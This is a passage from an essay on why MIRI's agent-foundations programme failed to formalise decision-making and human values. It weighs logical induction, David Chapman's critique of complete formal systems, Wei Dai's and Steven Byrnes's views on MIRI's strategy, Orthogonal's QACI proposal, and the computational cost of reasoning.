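Someone replied with the example of an agent that has measured two sides of a right triangle and could compute the third, but hasn't. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the two shorter sides are 20 and 21, which makes the longest side 29. The agent sells for 70 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the length is 29, and a bookmaker who has done the calculation buys it, certain to gain 30 cents. It is hard to say whether this is a Dutch book, which would make the agent irrational, or a bookmaker using inside information, as with a fixed horse race. The defender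 of logical induction suggested giving up the distinction. The agent can learn to avoid logical mistakes the same way it learns that the sun rises every morning, and it is guaranteed to lose only a limited amount before it does.

The questioner wasn't persuaded, and replied that an agent that can't calculate a length can still spread its probability over the possible values so that no equally ignorant bookmaker can exploit it. If the agent keeps losing to someone better informed, it should stop betting with that person, whether the bets are about horses or triangles. The defender agreed with this last point and had no objection to using numbers for degrees of belief, but argued that if "probability" means obeying the standard axioms, an agent with limited computing power cannot enforce them all. It can avoid the Dutch books that are easy to compute, but may remain vulnerable to those that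 are hard to compute.

The defender is right about the axioms. Even if the agent's 70% is consistent with its probabilities for the other lengths, it conflicts with the fact that 20² + 21² = 29², which the axioms also require the agent to know. The questioner's instinct that mathematical and ordinary uncertainty deserve similar treatment is also sound, and the market construction depends on it. Logical induction adds an exact statement of which Dutch books a limited reasoner should eventually avoid, and a proof that some program avoids them.

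### From one solved problem to closure

Logical induction can still count as a step toward closure despite being slow, because Taylor's closure requires only that people could compute a decision in principle. But it covers only a small part of a decision. Suppose a company must decide whether to release software that may contain a serious bug. Whether the bug exists is a logical question, and a logical inductor will give it a probability, but with no date by which that probability becomes reliable. The company also needs to know what would happen under each choice, which may depend on how other firms predict its decision procedure, and it needs a number for how bad each kind of harm to its users would be. Logical induction provides neither, and assigning numbers to harms is the same problem of human values that MIRI started with.

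The result is still encouraging evidence about Yudkowsky's method. Philosophers had discussed logical uncertainty for decades, and about three years after MIRI made agent foundations a main focus, its researchers had a formal definition and a program that satisfies it. They had unusual help from the earlier literature, which contained a long list of properties to aim for and, in Hacking and Eells, calls for a weaker version of the Dutch book test. Nobody has a comparable test for a formal account of human values.

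## Explanations of the failure and what could come next

Taylor offers three possible explanations for MIRI's failure without choosing among them. Every totalizing meta-worldview may fail. MIRI may have started from roughly the right ideas but recruited the wrong team to finish them. Or the ideas themselves may have been wrong, in which case someone needs a different starting philosophy. Her commenters suggest two more causes, the variety of the world and the resources that reasoning requires.

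### Chapman's case against any complete system

The idea that all such worldviews fail comes from David Chapman, a former AI researcher who writes about the limits of formal methods. He defines his terms in *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, on his site Meaningness. "Rationality" means systematic, formal methods, and "reasonableness" means ordinary good sense. "Meta-rationality" is the informal skill of working out which methods suit a situation and how to apply them. Chapman thinks formal methods are hugely valuable, but he objects to "rationalism", the belief that they are enough on their own. Taylor's closure would be an example of this belief.

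In another Meaningness chapter, Chapman imagines a shepherd who lives before people had numbers. The shepherd drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the pen and removes one for each that returns, so an empty bucket means every sheep is home. Chapman proves this by induction. The number of pebbles in the bucket and the number of sheep outside both start at zero, and both rise by one when a sheep leaves and fall by one when a sheep returns, so they always match. He first came across the parable in an essay by Yudkowsky.

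The proof assumes that the bucket holds a definite number of pebbles. But some pebbles crumble, and if one breaks into a large piece and a flake, the shepherd must decide whether the flake counts. He can avoid this by picking hard pebbles of similar size, but then he has to judge how similar they must be and how far to trust his own eye. A minimum weight would replace that judgment with a rule, though someone would still have to decide that weight is the right test and that the scale works. Chapman concludes that formal rules can do more and more of the work but will always need some informal judgment.

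This threatens closure because people would have to formalize a decision before they could compute the answer, and Chapman denies that the formalizing can itself be formal. In an example from *Making meta-rationality available*, a software team argues at length about what a "product" really is, while an impatient programmer wants to make it a database object and move on, which would take ten lines of code. Those ten lines would pass Yudkowsky's test because they compile, but the quality of the software may still depend on the argument. Chapman also warns, in Meaningness' *The ethnomethodological flip*, that poker and chess (Yudkowsky's main example) are misleading models of reasoning, because people designed these games to exclude outside factors.

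A Bayesian might say the shepherd should be 80% confident that the flake is a pebble. Chapman accepts in Meaningness that probabilistic methods are indispensable in many technical fields, but he thinks there is no fact about whether the flake is a pebble. The Bayesian would do better to assign probabilities to events the shepherd cares about, such as a wolf eating a sheep tonight. A machine would then have to connect "sheep" and "eating" to its own model of the world, which is ontology identification, one of the five problems on Soares's list. So MIRI had already recognized much of the difficulty Chapman describes, and the disagreement is about whether mathematicians can solve it.

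Chapman's denial depends on what he counts as a system. In a reply to a reader on the Meaningness page *Comments on “Part Two”*, he defines a system roughly as a set of rules that a person can consciously follow and that fit in a book weighing under ten kilograms. People recognize pebbles without such a book, and so do image-recognition networks, which run on millions of learned numbers that nobody could follow by hand. If thought is computation, as Yudkowsky assumes, some program does this informal thinking too. Chapman's argument therefore doesn't rule out a machine that decides well in every domain, but it gives reason to doubt that anyone could write down how the machine does this in terms people can use, as executable philosophy requires.

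Chapman's alternative is also unfinished. In *Meta-rational practices*, Chapman (2024) writes that meta-rationality cannot have a technical manual, and he concedes elsewhere that nobody has fully worked out a theory of it. One commenter on Taylor's essay found him convincing about why the Sequences' hopes failed, but complained that he keeps hinting at a supremely fruitful replacement without ever presenting it.

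### How much one failure proves

Taylor says that one failed attempt is Bayesian evidence for Chapman's position. As with the evidence against Yudkowsky's method, its strength depends on how likely failure was anyway. In an invented example, a reader starts at even odds and treats failure as certain if Chapman is right. If the reader thinks failure was 90% likely even if he is wrong, one failure again raises their belief in his view only from 50% to about 53%, and it would take 21 independent failures to reach 90%. If they think it was 50% likely, one failure raises their belief to about 67%, and four would be enough to reach 90%.

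For about ten people working for about ten years, a 90% chance of failure seems closer to the truth, so MIRI's failure alone shouldn't change anyone's view much. The commenter who traced reduction to mathematics back to Democritus concluded that most of the worldview is roughly right but incomplete. That long history also supports Chapman's view, since it contains many other attempts and none produced a complete system. But it did produce probability theory, expected utility and the Turing machine, each of which made something exact that people had previously left to judgment. Chapman expects such gains never to add up to a complete system, but someone who thinks the work needs another century would expect the same record so far.

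### The right ideas and the wrong team

Taylor credits Wei Dai and Michael Vassar with saying early on that a small technical team could not complete the philosophy. Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money and his work on decision theory. Vassar was once president of the organization that became MIRI.

Wei Dai began arguing against MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI in 2004, when he suggested that it might do more good by publicizing the dangers of unsafe AI and studying how to enhance human intelligence. Around 2013 he turned to the programme's foundations. He said that Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction had both looked very good, but had then proved incomplete or not quite right. If MIRI produced more ideas of that sort, he didn't see how it could become confident that they were the final answer.

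Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that a small team could not have found every hidden safety problem in time, so it could never have justified the confidence needed to launch a world-altering AI. A cautious team would have refused to launch, which makes the plan pointless, and a team that launched anyway would have been reckless. He points to cryptography, where some widely used systems with published security proofs turned out to be insecure years later because a proof relied on a wrong assumption, even though a whole field had reason to look for flaws. A team working on philosophy would have even less to check its answers against. He also thinks it is a bad plan to settle philosophical problems on a deadline and build the answers into an AI while most professional philosophers disagree.

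A commenter asked why anyone should defer to professional philosophers if, as Yudkowsky thinks, bad incentives have broken their field. The same commenter gave much of the answer, which is that you can be confident other people are wrong without being confident that you are right. In another exchange, a commenter said that cryptography experts can build systems that are probably secure, as long as certain mathematical conjectures hold and attackers use only certain methods. That is true, but nobody has been able to state the equivalent conditions for a theory of human values.

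Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave the fullest reply, which he described as about a quarter devil's advocacy. He expects someone to build superhuman AI eventually, and he thinks even an international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, would use untested ethics and miss hidden problems. He understood the argument for MIRI's plan to be that it was very bad but every other plan was worse. In his view, Wei Dai could not refute that argument by listing the plan's faults and had to compare the plan with an alternative. Wei Dai proposed delaying AI while using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people of exceptional intelligence. Byrnes answered that existing geniuses have advanced unfriendly AI more than Friendly AI, and that extra ones would probably speed up both.

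Byrnes is right about how to choose between plans, but the best available plan can still be nearly certain to fail, so his reply doesn't show that MIRI had a good chance of success. Wei Dai's dilemma explains why nobody should have trusted a finished theory from MIRI, but it does less to explain why MIRI didn't produce one. It applies to a team that has finished its theory and must decide whether to trust it, and MIRI never finished one. Wei Dai himself says that Yudkowsky's ideas for a safe AI "fell wide of the mark", and he thinks this was lucky, because a near miss might have tempted MIRI to launch.

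The makeup of MIRI's team may partly explain the failure. Commenting on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, Wei Dai described MIRI's plan as relying on a small team with "potentially just 1 philosopher". Taylor says that MIRI recruited mainly mathematicians and computer scientists. Nobody has tested whether a team with more philosophers would have done better. A reply in the same discussion argued in the plan's defense that it "failed gracefully", because trying to understand agency first did less harm when it failed than pouring computing power into systems nobody understood.

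People also disagree about whether MIRI expected its own team to solve the problem by itself. One commenter, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered that the strategy was to do technical work while also building a large public field. Taylor remembered discussions inside MIRI of "pivotal acts". These are interventions drastic enough to remove the danger from AI, such as melting all the world's GPUs (the chips that train AI models). She once suggested using AI to make billions of dollars and was told that a pivotal act had to be much bigger. If the commenter is right, MIRI's failure was partly a failure to attract other researchers, and the size of its own team matters less.

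Taylor mostly didn't see people acting as if MIRI's ideas were right and only its strategy was wrong. Her main exception was Orthogonal, a European nonprofit whose founding announcement, *Orthogonal*, predicted significant progress within "months to years". Its leading project, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), would define an AI's goal by referring to a real event in which a person receives a question in a computer file and later saves an answer. The goal would depend on what that person would have answered to a different question, such as what the AI should value, so nobody would have to write out human values in advance. A mathematical version of the plan by Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson of Orthogonal is on carado's LessWrong page. Chapman's difficulty also applies here, since the machine has to identify the file and the person within a physical description of the world.

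Orthogonal's donation page still presents the group as active, but it repeats the founding announcement almost word for word, including the prediction, so it is weak evidence of current work. Another sign of interest is that Resolution, a research organization formerly called Sequent, was hiring for agent foundations in 2026, as Ngo mentions in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. Taylor also counts her own writing on MIRI's problems as showing some interest in this explanation, although she says this writing tends to widen the philosophy instead of completing it.

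### A different starting philosophy

Even if the starting ideas were wrong, Taylor advises against trying now to write a new set of Sequences around better ones. She argues that when Yudkowsky wrote his, he could build on Bayesian reasoning and expected utility, which technical elites already knew and respected. The standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* covers both. She doesn't think enough credible abstractions are circulating today to make up a new worldview.

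She attributes this partly to social change. She says fewer people believe in neoliberalism, meritocracy and much of science, and fewer think the times call for apolitical technical reasoning. She adds that postmodernism, which she describes as a general critique of grand narratives, has reached more of the technical elite, while people concerned with AI risk have moved toward politics and experiments on deep learning. She gives no data for these claims. The last is the easiest to support, because MIRI moved to policy work and Arb Research counted far more people testing AI models than working on agent foundations. The broader claims may be true, but they concern how many people would accept a new philosophy, not whether it would be correct.

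One commenter offered a counterexample, the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who has built a worldview mostly from the universality of computation and Karl Popper's ideas about explanation. Universality means that a single machine, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other machine can. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch insists that only physical objects compute and that science aims to discover what the world is really like, not merely to make predictions. His view is an alternative to Yudkowsky's starting point because Solomonoff induction scores a hypothesis by its length and its predictions, and does not separately measure how well it explains anything.

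Deutsch shows that someone can build a broad worldview from other concepts. But he published its main ideas in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), about a decade before the Sequences, so they don't show that new abstractions have become credible since. They are also further from being executable, because programmers can implement Bayes' rule but nobody has a comparable formula for how good an explanation is.

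### A varied world and costly reasoning

A commenter called tailcalled blamed the failure on a mistaken picture of the world. Tailcalled argued that people in Yudkowsky's tradition expected that becoming extremely good at learning one part of the world would make it easy to get into the rest, and that this failed because the parts are too different. Another commenter added examples, noting that mastering the hula hoop doesn't prepare anyone to run a hedge fund.

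The main reply was that people can work out the special tricks of each field through consistent thinking and contact with the world, and that philosophies based on this approach succeeded so well that we call them science. Tailcalled answered that nobody has contact with every field, and asked whether knowing physics tells you how to run a company. The reply is right about the rules of consistent thinking. Bayes' rule works whether or not farming resembles chip manufacturing, and a farmer can use it on evidence about farming. Tailcalled's point is stronger against the hope that a few general principles will save people from gathering evidence about each field.

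The commenter with the hula hoop also raised an exception. Training an AI to predict the next word of a text seems to give it many unrelated abilities, including proving theorems. The exception has grown stronger since 2024, as language models now solve famous open problems in mathematics. Tailcalled attributed the models' success to training data that already covers so many fields. If that is right, they are good evidence that one general learning method can work in a great many fields if it gets the data, but not that mastery of one field leads to mastery of the others.

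Another commenter thought that most of the philosophical premises were sound but that MIRI had underestimated how hard it is to reason from them without experimental results. Solomonoff induction illustrates the difficulty because it considers every computable hypothesis. A string of 300 bits stores fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text, yet there are about 10⁹⁰ such strings, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No one can test every hypothesis even of that length, so a practical reasoner needs a way to find promising ones, and much of that ability comes from experience.

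Aaronson argues more generally in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the resources a computation needs matter to philosophy, including the puzzle of reasoners who cannot know every consequence of their beliefs. A contributor to *Paradigms for computation* says that what an unconstrained machine could do turned out to be basically irrelevant to today's AI.

That is a good explanation of why MIRI's mathematics didn't lead to Friendly AI. It explains the missing closure less well, since even with unlimited computing power, MIRI would not know which values to put into the formula. The same commenter thought Friendly AI mostly didn't require philosophical progress, and so did not see MIRI's failure as a reason to give up on Friendly AI.

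### Where new ideas might come from

Taylor accepts that people have to rely on reasonableness and meta-rationality for now. Chapman sees this as permanent, but Taylor attributes it to the current state of the theory. She recommends wide interdisciplinary study and suggests that new ideas about agency might come from people who experiment with deep learning systems and try to understand them, or from reading older philosophers such as Kant, as Popper did.

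The discussion under *What just happened* bears on the first of these suggestions. One commenter doubted that intelligence is simple enough for theories like those of physics. Someone replied that motion must have looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, and that it is hard to tell a messy subject from one nobody understands yet. An early contributor to agent foundations was more modest about the field, calling it an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AIs that companies are now developing.

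The comparison with Newton fits Taylor's forecast better than it fits MIRI's original approach. Newton worked from Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's experiments with falling bodies. In 2013, MIRI's researchers had no generally capable AI to observe, but researchers now have many. They can test a theory against these systems, though more observations don't guarantee that they will find one.

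Taylor has kept working on the foundations herself. On 19 September 2024, fifteen days after her essay on executable philosophy, she posted "The Obliqueness Thesis", which argues that an agent's values and beliefs don't separate cleanly. The expected-utility formula separates them completely, with probabilities in one factor and utilities in the other. If she is right, the formula describes real agents poorly, and a successor to executable philosophy would have to change one of the three tools Yudkowsky started with.
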